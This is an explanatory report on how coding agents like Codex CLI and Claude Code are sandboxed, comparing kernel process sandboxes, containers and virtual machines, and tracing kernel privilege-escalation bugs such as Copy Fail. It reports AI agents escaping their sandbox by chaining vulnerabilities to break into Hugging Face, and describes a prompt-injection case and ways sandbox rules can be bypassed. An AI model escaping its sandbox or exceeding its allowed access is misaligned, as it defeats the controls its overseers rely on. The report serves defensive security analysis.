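# Kernel-level process sandboxes and hardware virtualization as security boundaries for coding agents

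## The kernel, the hypervisor and what an agent's sandbox has to stop

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read and edit a project's files and run commands on a developer's computer. Two well-known examples are OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. An agent normally runs under the developer's own account, with all of that account's rights. A sandbox takes some of those rights away. Some sandboxes are sets of rules that the computer's existing operating system enforces on the agent's commands. Others run the commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which the processor's hardware keeps separate from the real one. Virtual machines have a better reputation for security, but they use more memory and are less convenient. Whether a developer should use one depends on how often an operating system's rules fail against someone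 trying to break them, and on whether the attackers a coding agent is likely to face would try.

### One command on its way to the kernel

Suppose the agent runs `npm install`, which fetches the packages a JavaScript project depends on. The command has to read the project's list of packages, connect to a server, write the downloaded files to disk and start any installation scripts the packages contain. It needs the kernel for all of these steps, because the processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode, where they can calculate and use their own memory but cannot directly access the disk, the network card or another program's memory. The kernel is the part of the operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and handles every program's requests.

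Such a request is a system call, which Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* defines as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". To open the list of packages, `npm` puts the number of the call that opens a file and the memory address of the file's name in the processor's registers. It then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to privileged mode and starts running the kernel's code. The kernel finds the file, checks its permissions against the account that `npm` is running under, applies any sandbox rules for the process, and returns a handle to the file or an error.

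A blog article, *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), describes the same path on a Mac. Seatbelt, the macOS kernel's sandbox, enforces a written profile of permitted operations, which a library compiles and passes to the kernel. The kernel has around 300 points where it checks a policy before continuing. When a system call reaches one of them, Seatbelt checks the request against a policy that covers every process on the machine, then against the process's own profile. If the request is refused, the program normally gets the error "operation not permitted". A process cannot remove its profile once it is applied, and programs that the process starts can inherit it.

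The kernel stores the sandbox's rules in its own memory and runs the code that checks them. If a bug anywhere in the kernel, even in code unrelated to the sandbox, lets a program write to that memory, the program can delete the rules, make itself an administrator, or read the disk without permission. This is kernel privilege escalation, in which an ordinary program uses a kernel bug to gain full control of the machine that kernel runs. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the example of Dirty Cow, an older flaw in how Linux handled pages of memory, which the kernel's developers have long since patched. An attacker needed only to run an ordinary program on an affected Linux machine to gain control of a page that belonged to the system.

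The attack surface is the code that untrusted input can reach, and where a bug could therefore be exploited. It is large for a program on Linux. A software engineer's blog post, *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), describes it as roughly 340 system calls in front of tens of millions of lines of C. Those are one person's round figures, and much of the code is drivers for hardware that any given laptop lacks, but the order of magnitude explains why people keep finding bugs in it.

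### Three arrangements in four layers

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares sandbox products using a four-layer model. The agent's program is at the top. Below it are whichever kernel answers its system calls, a mediator that passes on what must reach the real machine, and the real machine's kernel. The real machine, including its kernel, is the host, and a virtual machine with its own kernel is a guest. An escape occurs when code in the sandbox gains host access that the sandbox was meant to deny.

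| Layer | Process sandbox or container | User-space kernel | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | The agent's command | The agent's command | The agent's command |
| Guest or substitute kernel | None: the command uses the host kernel | An ordinary program that answers system calls itself | A complete kernel, usually Linux |
| Mediator | For a container, the runtime that sets up its limits | The same program, through a few system calls of its own | The virtual machine monitor, which emulates disks and network cards |
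| Host kernel | Answers every permitted call and enforces the rules | Answers the substitute kernel's calls | Answers the monitor's calls and, on Linux, contains the hypervisor |
| Code an attacker has to break | The host kernel | The substitute kernel, then the host kernel | The guest kernel, then the monitor or the hypervisor |

In a process sandbox, the host's own kernel restricts a program, and there is no second kernel. A container is a more elaborate version in which the host kernel confines a group of processes with namespaces, resource limits and usually a filter on system calls. Namespaces are a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of files, processes, users or the network, but the process still sends its system calls to the host kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that every published kernel flaw an ordinary program can trigger applies inside the container exactly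 as it does on the host. One working exploit against a permitted call is enough to compromise the host. gVisor's developers describe the confined program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have an interest in saying so because they offer a rival design, but the claim follows from the shared kernel.

gVisor is a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that answers the sandboxed program's system calls itself so that few reach the host kernel. When the agent's command requests its process ID, for example, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host kernel. An attacker who exploits a bug in gVisor gains control of a tightly confined process, and still needs a second bug in the host kernel that can be reached through the small set of calls gVisor is allowed to make. According to gVisor's developers, the two kernels share no code, so a single flaw is unlikely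 to affect both.

A virtual machine gives the program a complete kernel and a set of emulated devices. It depends on two pieces of host software. The hypervisor uses the processor's virtualization features to run separate machines on one computer, and Linux has one built in, called KVM. The virtual machine monitor, or VMM, is a host program that sets up the machine, gives it memory and emulates its devices. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few emulated devices, designed to start fast and use little memory. Firecracker is the best-known VMM for microVMs. Malicious code that exploits the guest kernel gains full control of the guest but of nothing outside it. To escape the guest, it must also exploit a bug in the VMM's device code or in the hypervisor.

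The cases in the last row of the table vary a good deal. A program that already has administrator rights in the guest, as an agent often does, doesn't need to attack the guest kernel. KVM is part of the host kernel, so a bad enough bug in KVM gives an attacker control of the host in one step. gVisor's developers add that some device code for virtual machines also runs in the host kernel and can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the monitor is frequently an unconfined program. Their product competes with virtual machines, but their point about the monitor is a reasonable one on a laptop. A monitor that runs unconfined under the user's account can read the user's files, so an attacker who takes it over can read them too, without a bug in the host kernel.

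None of these arrangements does much to stop hardware side channels, in which one program infers another's data from the timing or caches of a processor they share. gVisor's developers rely on the host kernel and the hardware to defend against these attacks, and note that virtual machines depend on them too.

### Access control and attack surface

Sandboxes do two separate jobs. Access control determines which files and network hosts a program may use, while attack-surface reduction limits how much kernel code the program can reach. A sandbox can be strict about one and lax about the other, so a comparison that mixes them up will go wrong.

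Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an unprivileged process restrict which files and network ports it may use, mainly does access control. Its maintainer, Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, says its purpose is to restrict "ambient rights", the access to files and network that a program has simply because of the account it runs under. If a Landlock rule confines `npm` to the project's folder, the kernel refuses its request for the developer's SSH key, the file that opens the developer's servers. But the kernel's code still has to process that request, and `npm` can still make nearly every other system call. In a threat model proposed for the kernel's documentation in July 2026, Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v1] landlock*, describes Landlock as only the access-control layer of a sandbox. He leaves filtering the arguments of system calls to seccomp, and says that a flaw in Landlock's own code that let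 a program take over the kernel would count as a kernel vulnerability. Seatbelt also mainly does access control, but its profiles can name a much wider range of operations. Apple describes *App Sandbox*, its ready-made policy for Mac applications, as "access control technology".

Seccomp can do the other job, limiting the kernel code a process can reach. This Linux feature lets a process give up system calls, or some arguments to them, for itself and its children. A seccomp filter runs before the kernel acts on a call, and rejecting the call puts most of the code behind it, including any bugs, out of reach. But a filter is of little use for controlling access to particular files, because it can check only the call's number and the values in the registers. Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* says "System call filtering isn't a sandbox" and explains that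 a filter may not follow a pointer into memory, where the file's name is stored. A filter can therefore stop a program from opening files, but it cannot allow access to the project folder while blocking access to the SSH key.

Some mechanisms fall on both sides of this division. A filter that blocks socket creation reduces the attack surface and also cuts off the network, and Landlock, once it restricts files, also denies calls that rearrange mounted file systems. The more serious difficulty for a coding agent is that a filter works best when it closely fits one program. gVisor's developers point out that a general filter, meant for most workloads, ends up allowing access to most of the kernel. An agent's workload is very general because its commands include compilers, test suites, package managers and databases.

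When an agent runs in a virtual machine, an attacker faces the guest's kernel instead of the host's, but access control hardly changes. Somebody still has to decide which host folders appear inside the virtual machine and which servers it may contact. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) presents a microVM sandbox he built for Macs. It gives the guest read and write access to the current folder, and he lists as an accepted risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything there. Likewise, code that cannot escape a virtual machine can still send out every secret it can read if the machine has an open internet connection (shayon.dev).

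### What the makers undertake to protect

A security boundary here means a separation that its maker commits to maintaining against deliberate attackers, treating any breach as a bug to fix. Microsoft publishes a list of these boundaries for Windows, each of which separates the code and data of domains that Microsoft trusts to different degrees. It issues a security update for a flaw if the flaw violates a listed boundary or security feature and is severe enough. The list includes the boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel, and the one between virtual machines. Windows Server Containers, which share a kernel, are not on it. Microsoft does not intend them for customers who may attack one another, and directs such customers to containers that each run in a virtual machine. The kernel boundary still applies inside a Windows Server Container, and Microsoft treats it as a bug if a program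 under an unprivileged account there can become an administrator.

Linux offers comparable guarantees. By default, according to *The Linux Kernel threat model* in the kernel documentation, an unprivileged user can keep files, memory and communications private from other unprivileged users, and a user without special privileges cannot alter the kernel's memory or state. A bug that breaks either guarantee is a security breach. The document does not count as breaches actions that a user already has the privileges to perform. The guarantees therefore protect accounts from one another, but an agent works inside the developer's account, so the kernel is behaving as designed when it lets the agent read the developer's SSH key with the developer's own rights.

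A process sandbox restricts a process beyond the limits of its user account. For Landlock, Salaün proposes treating these restrictions as a proper security boundary. The sandboxed process would be considered potentially malicious, and it would be a security bug if the process performed an action that its own rules should deny. This boundary covers only the operations that the rules cover, which do not yet include, for instance, changes to a file's permissions or owner.

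### Five threats

An agent's sandbox has to withstand five threats. Sorted by the skill each requires, they range from a simple mistake to research-grade hacking.

Model error can cause damage without an attacker. The agent might delete the wrong folder or overwrite a settings file outside its workspace, the project folder it is allowed to change. For laptops, shayon.dev focuses mainly on this threat, describing an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused".

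Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might use a comment in a bug report to tell the agent to read the developer's credentials and post them to a web address. The resulting command opens a file and makes a network connection. The kernel routinely does both for legitimate programs, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about kernels.

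A malicious dependency brings the attacker's own code onto the machine when the agent installs a package. Prasakis mentions one route specific to language models, in which the model hallucinates a plausible package name and someone has already published malware under that name. The attacker's code runs directly, so the attacker no longer has to act through the model. The code can inspect its environment, try a hundred things in a second, or stay inactive until the developer runs the project outside the sandbox.

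The same package can carry a known kernel exploit. Someone else has already developed and published the exploit, so the attacker mostly needs luck or speed. It works only if the machine is still unpatched and the sandbox leaves the vulnerable code reachable.

Finally, an attacker may exploit a flaw that nobody has reported and for which no fix exists. Finding such flaws used to require well-funded specialists, but the agent itself may now be able to do it. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026 after discovering and chaining several vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox. His account is brief and second-hand, and it concerns network controls; he does not report that a host kernel was compromised. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best run completed 22 of 32 steps of a simulated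 attack on a company network. Results kept improving with more computing effort for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. This evidence also concerns networks, so it makes it more plausible that agents could find new kernel flaws but does not show how often that would happen on a laptop.

Instead of sorting threats in this way, Prasakis treats the agent as an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, whatever the reason for its hostility. This has some merit, since a boundary that holds against the worst case also holds against the others. But this approach assumes in advance how strong the boundary has to be, because a mistyped deletion and an unknown kernel exploit then call for the same defence. He acknowledges the gap, writing that the right question about Seatbelt and microVMs is under which threat model to compare them, and leaves that question to a separate study.

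### Many customers or one user

The case for hardware virtualization developed in data centres, where cloud providers run programs for many customers on one computer. Any of those customers may be hostile, and anyone with a payment card can become one. If they all share a kernel, a single kernel exploit gives one customer access to everybody's data. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to look for such a flaw, and can take as long as necessary on a machine that routinely runs unfamiliar code. Amazon runs its customers' Lambda functions inside Firecracker microVMs, as Prasakis notes.

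Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider one intermediate case, in which a single operator runs generated code on their own infrastructure and trusts the infrastructure but not the code. They exclude attacks between customers.

A laptop has one user, so there is no other user's data to steal, and almost everything worth stealing already belongs to the account the agent runs under: SSH keys, cloud tokens, browser sessions and source code. On such a machine, according to shayon.dev, the concern is an agent that reads keys, sends secrets out or writes outside the project, "not kernel exploitation". Agents often run without any sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents currently ran them in one. He recruited through his own contacts and university forums, and he treats the figure as anecdotal.

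How much a kernel exploit helps someone steal an SSH key from a laptop therefore depends on the sandbox. Without a sandbox, the exploit adds little because any command can already read the key. The same is true if the sandbox leaves the key readable and the network open. If the sandbox's rules hide the key and close the network, an attacker has to exploit the kernel that enforces those rules or find a mistake in them.

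## The process sandboxes in Codex CLI and Claude Code

Codex CLI and Claude Code both apply rules of this kind to the commands that their models run. They use namespaces and seccomp on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, all of which are existing operating system features. One reason to use such rules is that asking the developer to approve each command works badly. Anthropic found in its telemetry that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The kernel enforces the rules whether or not the developer is paying attention, but their security depends on the kernel, most of which the command can still reach.

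### One command through the Linux sandbox

Suppose again that the agent runs `npm install`, this time in Codex on Linux with the network off, which is the default. Codex first starts a helper program, which starts bubblewrap (`bwrap`), an open-source tool that builds sandboxes without administrator rights. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), bubblewrap then creates new user, process and network namespaces. The process namespace hides the developer's other running programs, and the network namespace has no connection to the outside. Next, bubblewrap mounts the host's whole file system read-only, mounts the workspace on top of it as writable, and remounts a few workspace folders, such as `.git` and `.codex`, read-only. It can also mask files the developer has marked unreadable.

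The helper now runs a second time, inside the namespaces, and sets the `no_new_privs` flag. From then on, neither the process nor anything it starts can gain privileges by launching a set-user-ID program such as `sudo`, which runs with its owner's rights instead of the caller's. Linux requires this flag before an unprivileged process may install a seccomp filter. Without it, according to the manual page published by Arch Linux, a process could install a malicious filter and compromise a privileged program by starting it under that filter.

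After setting the flag, the helper installs its filter and replaces itself with `npm`. Every program that `npm` starts inherits the filter, the flag and the restricted view of the files. If an installation script tries to add a line to the developer's `.bashrc`, the kernel returns an error because the file is on a read-only mount. If the script tries to contact a server, the filter rejects the call that creates an internet socket, returning "operation not permitted" before the kernel's networking code runs. The downloads that `npm install` needs fail in the same way, so Codex has to ask the developer for network access.

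Claude Code builds its Linux sandbox with the same tool but lets commands reach the network through a proxy. According to Anthropic, the proxy runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and relays traffic to servers that the developer has allowed. `npm` uses the proxy, so it works once the developer allows its registry server. A database driver that opens its own connection fails with "network is unreachable" because its network namespace has no route to outside networks. Codex has a similar proxy mode.

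By default, both sandboxes leave the developer's SSH key readable. Codex's read-only mount covers the entire disk, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default lets commands read credential files. Unless the developer adds the key's folder to the list of files that commands may not read, only the network rules prevent a command from sending the key to an attacker.

### Landlock's reduced role

Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) describes a Linux sandbox that used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access. Bubblewrap replaced Landlock as the default for file access on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *linux sandbox* (2026).

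Codex keeps Landlock as a fallback that the user must enable by name. Even then, Codex uses it only for file policies that its older code can express. That code lets a command read the whole disk and write to a list of folders, so it cannot hide a file from the command. For policies with exceptions inside a writable folder, Codex still uses bubblewrap, which enforces those exceptions. For a while in early 2026, Codex fell back to Landlock alone on machines that denied it user namespaces. It now warns the user at startup.

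Some of these limits come from Codex's code rather than from Landlock, which can restrict reading. An example by Salaün allows a program to read only the system folder `/usr`. Landlock's network rules suit an agent less well because they specify a port, such as 443 for encrypted web traffic, and so can't separate GitHub from an attacker's server on the same port. Claude Code's documented Linux sandbox consists of bubblewrap, a relay for the proxy and an optional seccomp filter, and does not include Landlock.

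### What the filters refuse

Codex's filter allows every system call by default and returns an error for a short list. The exact list is easiest to read in zerobox, an independent sandboxing package. Its Linux code evidently comes from Codex, since its error types still carry Codex's name, and OpenAI's change records confirm several of the entries. Claude Code's filter is optional and blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside review of Anthropic's sandbox package, also lists Unix sockets as the Linux filter's target.

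| Setting | System calls refused outright | Refused for some arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, network off | `connect`, `accept`, `accept4`, `bind`, `listen`, `getpeername`, `getsockname`, `shutdown`, `sendto`, `sendmmsg`, `recvmmsg`, `getsockopt`, `setsockopt`, `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev`, `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` | `socket` and `socketpair`, except for Unix sockets |
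| Codex, traffic through its proxy | `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev`, `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` | `socket`, except for internet sockets; `socketpair` for Unix sockets |
| Codex, unrestricted network | No filter | No filter |
| Claude Code, optional filter installed | None documented | Unix sockets |
| Claude Code, filter not installed | No filter | No filter |

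Nearly everything in the table serves network policy. In a comment in an earlier version of the code, OpenAI wrote that the filter "blocks outbound network access", and the entries that look unrelated also support that aim. OpenAI added the two `process_vm` calls to the filter in April 2026. These calls let one process read or change another's memory, and sandboxed code might have used them to tamper with the helpers that carry its traffic to the proxy.

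Blocking the three `io_uring` calls closed a larger gap. io_uring is a Linux feature that lets a program queue requests in memory for the kernel, without making a separate system call for each. Corbet (2026), in *Task-level io_uring restrictions*, describes it as in effect an independent system-call interface. He explains that seccomp does not work with io_uring, so programs that rely on seccomp disable io_uring entirely. OpenAI did this for Codex in *fix(linux-sandbox): block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy*. Although OpenAI filed the change under network policy, it also reduces the attack surface by preventing the command from reaching a whole kernel subsystem.

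A filter can also break ordinary tools. OpenAI allowed `recvfrom` because `cargo clippy`, a checker for Rust code, uses it to exchange messages with its child processes.

In Claude Code, the filter can block Unix sockets that the network namespace misses. These sockets often appear as files, so a command may be able to use one without any network. Docker's socket is dangerous because, according to Anthropic, access to it effectively gives access to the host. On Windows computers that run Linux through Microsoft's WSL2, a command can send Windows a request to launch a program through a Unix socket. Claude Code can block that request only if the optional filter is installed.

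Codex's strictest mode blocks 21 system calls, some only partly, out of the roughly 340 that shayon.dev counts. It allows the rest, including calls that open and rename files, map memory, start processes, control devices and create namespaces. An installation script can reach a bug in the kernel code that handles these calls, even where the usual permission checks would refuse the request. If a user gives Codex unrestricted network access, it lifts even the 21 restrictions. Neither filter therefore does much to stop a program from exploiting a kernel bug, unless the bug is in code reached through one of the calls in the table.

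OpenAI and Anthropic could make their sandboxes block more system calls, but that could break more of the tools an agent runs. Codex already blocks `ptrace`, which debuggers depend on.

### The cost of user namespaces

Normally, only an administrator can mount file systems or configure a network. Bubblewrap can do both from an ordinary account because a process that creates a user namespace becomes the administrator of that namespace. That process's administrator privileges cover only the mounts and network devices that belong to the namespace.

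The kernel runs much of the same code for this limited administrator as for the real one. Once, only people who already controlled the machine could use the code for mounting file systems or setting up packet filters, but now that code has to withstand attacks from any program on the machine. The feature that protects the developer's home folder from writes therefore also enlarges the attack surface.

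Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has restricted unprivileged user namespaces by default, which stops bubblewrap from working. It enforces the restriction with AppArmor, a Linux system that sets access rules for individual programs. Anthropic tells developers to add an AppArmor profile that exempts `bwrap`. The exemption does not extend to the commands that `bwrap` runs in the sandbox, so a hostile installation script cannot simply use it to create its own user namespace. But other programs under the developer's account can also start `bwrap`, with any options.

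On a Linux system without such a restriction, every program can already create user namespaces, so a sandbox that uses one adds no new exposure. The sandboxed command may even be able to create another namespace inside the first, since Codex's filter does not block `unshare` or `clone`, the system calls that create them. On a system with the restriction, installing the sandbox means giving up some protection against kernel exploits in return for file rules that stop careless deletions and injected commands.

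There are two ways around this trade-off. An administrator can install `bwrap` as a set-user-ID program, which then needs no user namespace, but a bug in it could give an attacker root access. Landlock and seccomp also work without user namespaces, and Codex's older sandbox could fall back on them alone, but OpenAI gave up that option when it moved to bubblewrap.

### The same command on a Mac

On macOS, Codex runs commands through the built-in `sandbox-exec` program, with a Seatbelt profile for the sandbox mode the user selected. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when the user restricts read access, Codex appends a curated list of system resources that common tools need, instead of allowing access to the whole system folder.

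If the installation script tries to write to `.bashrc`, the call reaches one of the kernel's policy checks, where Seatbelt applies the profile. The call fails because the file is outside the folders the profile makes writable. Network connections go through the same kind of check, and by default Claude Code's profile blocks all of them except the one to its proxy.

Under Seatbelt, a command works with the Mac's real folders, not a rearranged file system like bubblewrap's, and runs on the Mac's only kernel. Seatbelt allows or denies each operation. A profile can deny access to drivers and system services, which keeps some code out of reach. But a build needs files, memory, processes and usually a connection to the proxy, and an attacker can exploit a bug in the kernel code that handles any of these.

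A Seatbelt sandbox can fail through a flaw in the kernel or in a trusted service outside the sandbox, and Apple fixed one of each in early 2025. In January, macOS Sequoia 15.3 fixed CVE-2025-24118, a kernel bug that could let an app write to kernel memory. An attacker needed only to run code on an unpatched Mac. In March, Apple fixed CVE-2025-31191, which Microsoft had reported. That flaw let code escape Apple's App Sandbox, without corrupting kernel memory, by abusing the way macOS remembers which files a user has allowed an app to open. These fixes are not evidence that anyone broke out of an agent's sandbox, since Codex and Claude Code write their own profiles, which may block the service or call that an attack needs. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often such flaws occur.

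Claude Code has a setting that deliberately opens a version of the second route. By default, Claude Code blocks Apple Events, the messages one Mac application uses to control another. Developers can allow them so that commands such as `open` work, but Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command can then launch other applications outside the sandbox without a prompt.

Apple's manual page for `sandbox-exec` lists the command as deprecated, as Willison (2025) noted when he found it in Codex. This means that Apple advises against relying on the command and may remove it, but it doesn't imply that the kernel enforces profiles less strictly. The command was already deprecated in 2020, according to an article Willison cites, and Codex still uses it in 2026. The practical risk is that profiles will be hard to maintain. Willison calls the tool "grossly under-documented", so OpenAI has to write them with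 little official guidance, and a macOS update could break them.

### When the product gets the rules wrong

Even without a kernel exploit, a sandbox can fail if the product gives the kernel the wrong rule to enforce, as Codex did in 2025. When the model asks Codex to run a command, it can specify the folder to run it in. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) explains that Codex could treat that folder as the sandbox's writable folder, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session.

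The workspace boundary failed. A model could cross it by naming the wrong folder, either by mistake or because injected text told it to, without any flaw in Linux or macOS. Commands could then write files anywhere the developer's account could, which let them run code with the account's rights. Network access stayed blocked. OSV's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025) lists Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and gives a severity of 8.6 out of 10. OpenAI fixed the bug in version 0.39.0, which resolves and validates the path that sets the boundary.

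GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's sandbox package did not properly enforce the network sandbox when a policy listed no allowed domains, so sandboxed code could make outside requests. A user who left the list empty to block all network access might therefore not have blocked it. Version 0.0.16 fixed the error.

These bugs matter more to a laptop's owner than their simplicity suggests, because a confused model or a plain prompt injection could trigger them. A virtual machine would not necessarily have prevented the Codex bug. If a product lets the model choose which host folder to share with the guest, the guest can write to the wrong folder even if the hypervisor works correctly.

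Sandbox rules are hard to write correctly, partly because a harmless-looking file can later cause a command to run. A sandboxed process that can edit the agent's settings could grant itself permissions or add a hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox at set moments. Claude Code therefore denies writes to its own settings, Git's hooks and shell startup files, even inside the workspace. It also guards against files that would make Git treat the workspace as a repository with attacker-written configuration.

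Developers can reopen these gaps. Docker does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer may exempt `docker compose`, which starts containers described in a project file. Claude can write that file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it with the developer's full access. Anthropic states that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". Claude Code's file tools run outside it, as do any hooks and local tool servers that the developer adds. Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox package to put everything behind one boundary.

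## Copy Fail and the record of Linux kernel privilege escalation

Every rule in these Linux sandboxes depends on the kernel managing its own memory correctly. On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a kernel bug that broke one of the simplest rules, that a program cannot change a file it may only read. On an unpatched machine, any program running under an ordinary account could use the bug to gain the powers of root, the administrator's account on Linux. It affected nearly every mainstream distribution released since 2017.

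### How a read-only file can change

When a program reads a file, Linux keeps a copy of the contents in memory, in the page cache, and every program that later reads or runs the file gets that same copy. The kernel checks permissions and sandbox rules only when a program asks to open or change the file. If another part of the kernel writes to the cached copy by mistake, no check runs because no program asked to change the file.

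Copy Fail let a program overwrite the kernel's cached copy of any file it could read, four bytes at a time. The kernel runs programs from this cached copy, so changing the copy changes what runs. Some Linux programs, such as `su`, start with root's rights no matter who launches them, and an attacker who alters the cached copy of one can run it to become root. The file on disk doesn't change, and the altered copy disappears when the machine restarts or the kernel reuses the memory.

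*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) traces the bug to three changes, each reasonable by itself. In 2011 the kernel's developers added an encryption routine for IPsec, a protocol for encrypted network links. The routine used its output memory as scratch space, which did no harm because only other kernel code called it. In 2015 the developers opened such routines to ordinary programs through a socket type called AF_ALG, and a program could now hand over a file's cached pages directly instead of a copy. By then the routine was writing four bytes past the end of its result, but it still wrote only to output memory, and the cached pages were input. In 2017 a developer saved some work by using the same memory for input and output. The four extra bytes could then land in the cached pages of read-only files, and the bug remained for about nine years. The fix undoes the 2017 change, so input and output use separate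 memory again.

### The part AI played

Theori found Copy Fail with Xint Code, an AI code scanner it sells, so it has an interest in how the discovery is described. But in the company's own account, Im attributes the initial idea to the researcher Taeyang Lee, who had studied AF_ALG while working on exploits for a Google reward programme and suspected that cached file pages could reach the encryption code in ways nobody had examined. The prompt for Xint Code named the part of the kernel to search and pointed out this route. About an hour later, the scan had reported Copy Fail as its most severe finding, along with another privilege escalation bug. CERT/CC's *Linux kernel contains local privilege escalation vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) also credits Lee, with assistance from the tool.

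So Lee knew roughly where to look, and the scanner checked every path through the code. Im gives no figures for scans that found nothing, so the hour that one successful scan took is weak evidence of how long a typical search takes.

Theori reported the bug to the Linux kernel security team on 23 March. The developers committed the fix to the mainline kernel on 1 April, and Theori published the bug with a working exploit four weeks later. According to Borecraft (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 1 May and gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to patch it. At that point Microsoft had seen only preliminary testing of the exploit. The listing is evidence that somebody used the bug, but it does not show how many machines they attacked or whether any was a developer's laptop.

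### Why containers were exposed

Containers on one computer share a kernel and therefore a page cache. They often also share image layers, the sets of files from which Docker builds a container. Docker (2026) explains that if code in one container alters the cached copy of a shared file, the change also affects the host and every other container using that file. The code needed no privileges beyond those of a default container. In Red Hat's *A practical look at what happens when kernel bugs meet containers*, an engineer tried the exploit inside a container on OpenShift, the company's platform for running containers, and concluded that "your default controls probably aren't stopping it". A virtual machine has its own kernel and page cache, so the bug affects the guest's kernel but gives no direct way out to the host, according to CERT/CC.

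### Three filters and one socket type

A program had to create an AF_ALG socket to reach the bug. AF_ALG is passed as the first argument of the `socket` system call, so a seccomp filter can check for it and block the call.

Docker's default filter allowed AF_ALG when Theori published its findings. Docker Engine 29.4.2 blocked it, but 32-bit programs could still create AF_ALG sockets through an older call, `socketcall`, which passes the kernel only a pointer to the socket type. The filter cannot read the data behind a pointer, so Docker blocked `socketcall` altogether, which broke networking for many 32-bit programs. Version 29.4.3 allowed the call again and used AppArmor and SELinux, a similar system of access rules, to block AF_ALG. Both check when the kernel creates the socket, whichever call is used. On a host that uses neither, both 32-bit and 64-bit programs can still create AF_ALG sockets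 through `socketcall`.

Docker had met this obstacle before. Cormack's *Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile* limited containers to five socket types on the grounds that developers rarely audit the others. AF_ALG was not among the five. Cormack withdrew the change in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"* because of `socketcall`. In September 2026, Docker was still closing the same gap for another socket type, used to communicate with virtual machines.

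With the network off, Codex blocks every `socket` call except those for Unix sockets, so its filter should have blocked AF_ALG. Any protection from a bug in the encryption code is a side effect of that network rule. The published list of blocked calls does not mention `socketcall`, so it is unclear how the filter handles a 32-bit request.

The optional filter that Anthropic documents for Claude Code covers Unix sockets, so it should not block AF_ALG sockets. The sandbox's network namespace is unlikely to block them either, because an AF_ALG socket connects to the kernel's encryption code and needs no network.

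| Sandbox | Rule on creating sockets | Would it have refused AF_ALG? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker before 29.4.2 | Allows AF_ALG | No | Docker's own account |
| Docker 29.4.3 and later | Filter refuses the direct call; AppArmor or SELinux refuses both routes | Yes, if the host enforces one of the two; otherwise only the direct call | Docker's own account |
| Codex, network off | Allows only Unix sockets | Yes for the direct call; unclear for 32-bit calls | Inference from the list of calls |
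| Codex, unrestricted network | No filter | No | Inference |
| Claude Code, optional filter installed | Refuses Unix sockets | No | Inference from the documentation |
| Claude Code, filter not installed | No filter | No | Inference |

Codex also sets the `no_new_privs` flag, which stops a sandboxed command from gaining root's rights by launching `su`. This should defeat the published exploit in its usual form even if the sandbox fails to block the socket. But the altered copy of `su` would still be in the page cache, where the developer's other programs could run it outside the sandbox. Codex's read-only mount of the disk would not prevent this, since Copy Fail needed only read permission. These points are also inferences from how the bug and the sandbox work.

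### Dirty Frag and Fragnesia

Disabling the kernel module that contained the bug was a simple workaround for administrators who could not patch Copy Fail at once. It was no longer enough after Dirty Frag was published on 7 May, eight days after Theori's disclosure. Dirty Frag consists of two bugs that also let a program write to the page cache. One is in the kernel's code for IPsec (CVE-2026-43284), and the other is in RxRPC, a protocol for a network file system (CVE-2026-43500). Paganini (2026) writes in *Dirty Frag* that systems with the Copy Fail module disabled "remain fully exposed".

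Dirty Frag required only an ordinary local account. University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300* notes that the RxRPC bug works without creating a namespace, so Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces did not block it. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had privately reported this bug and a second one, in IPsec, on 29 and 30 April. An unrelated person then published details and an exploit for the IPsec bug, which ended the embargo early, according to The Hacker News (2026). The RxRPC bug had no patch on 8 May, according to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026).

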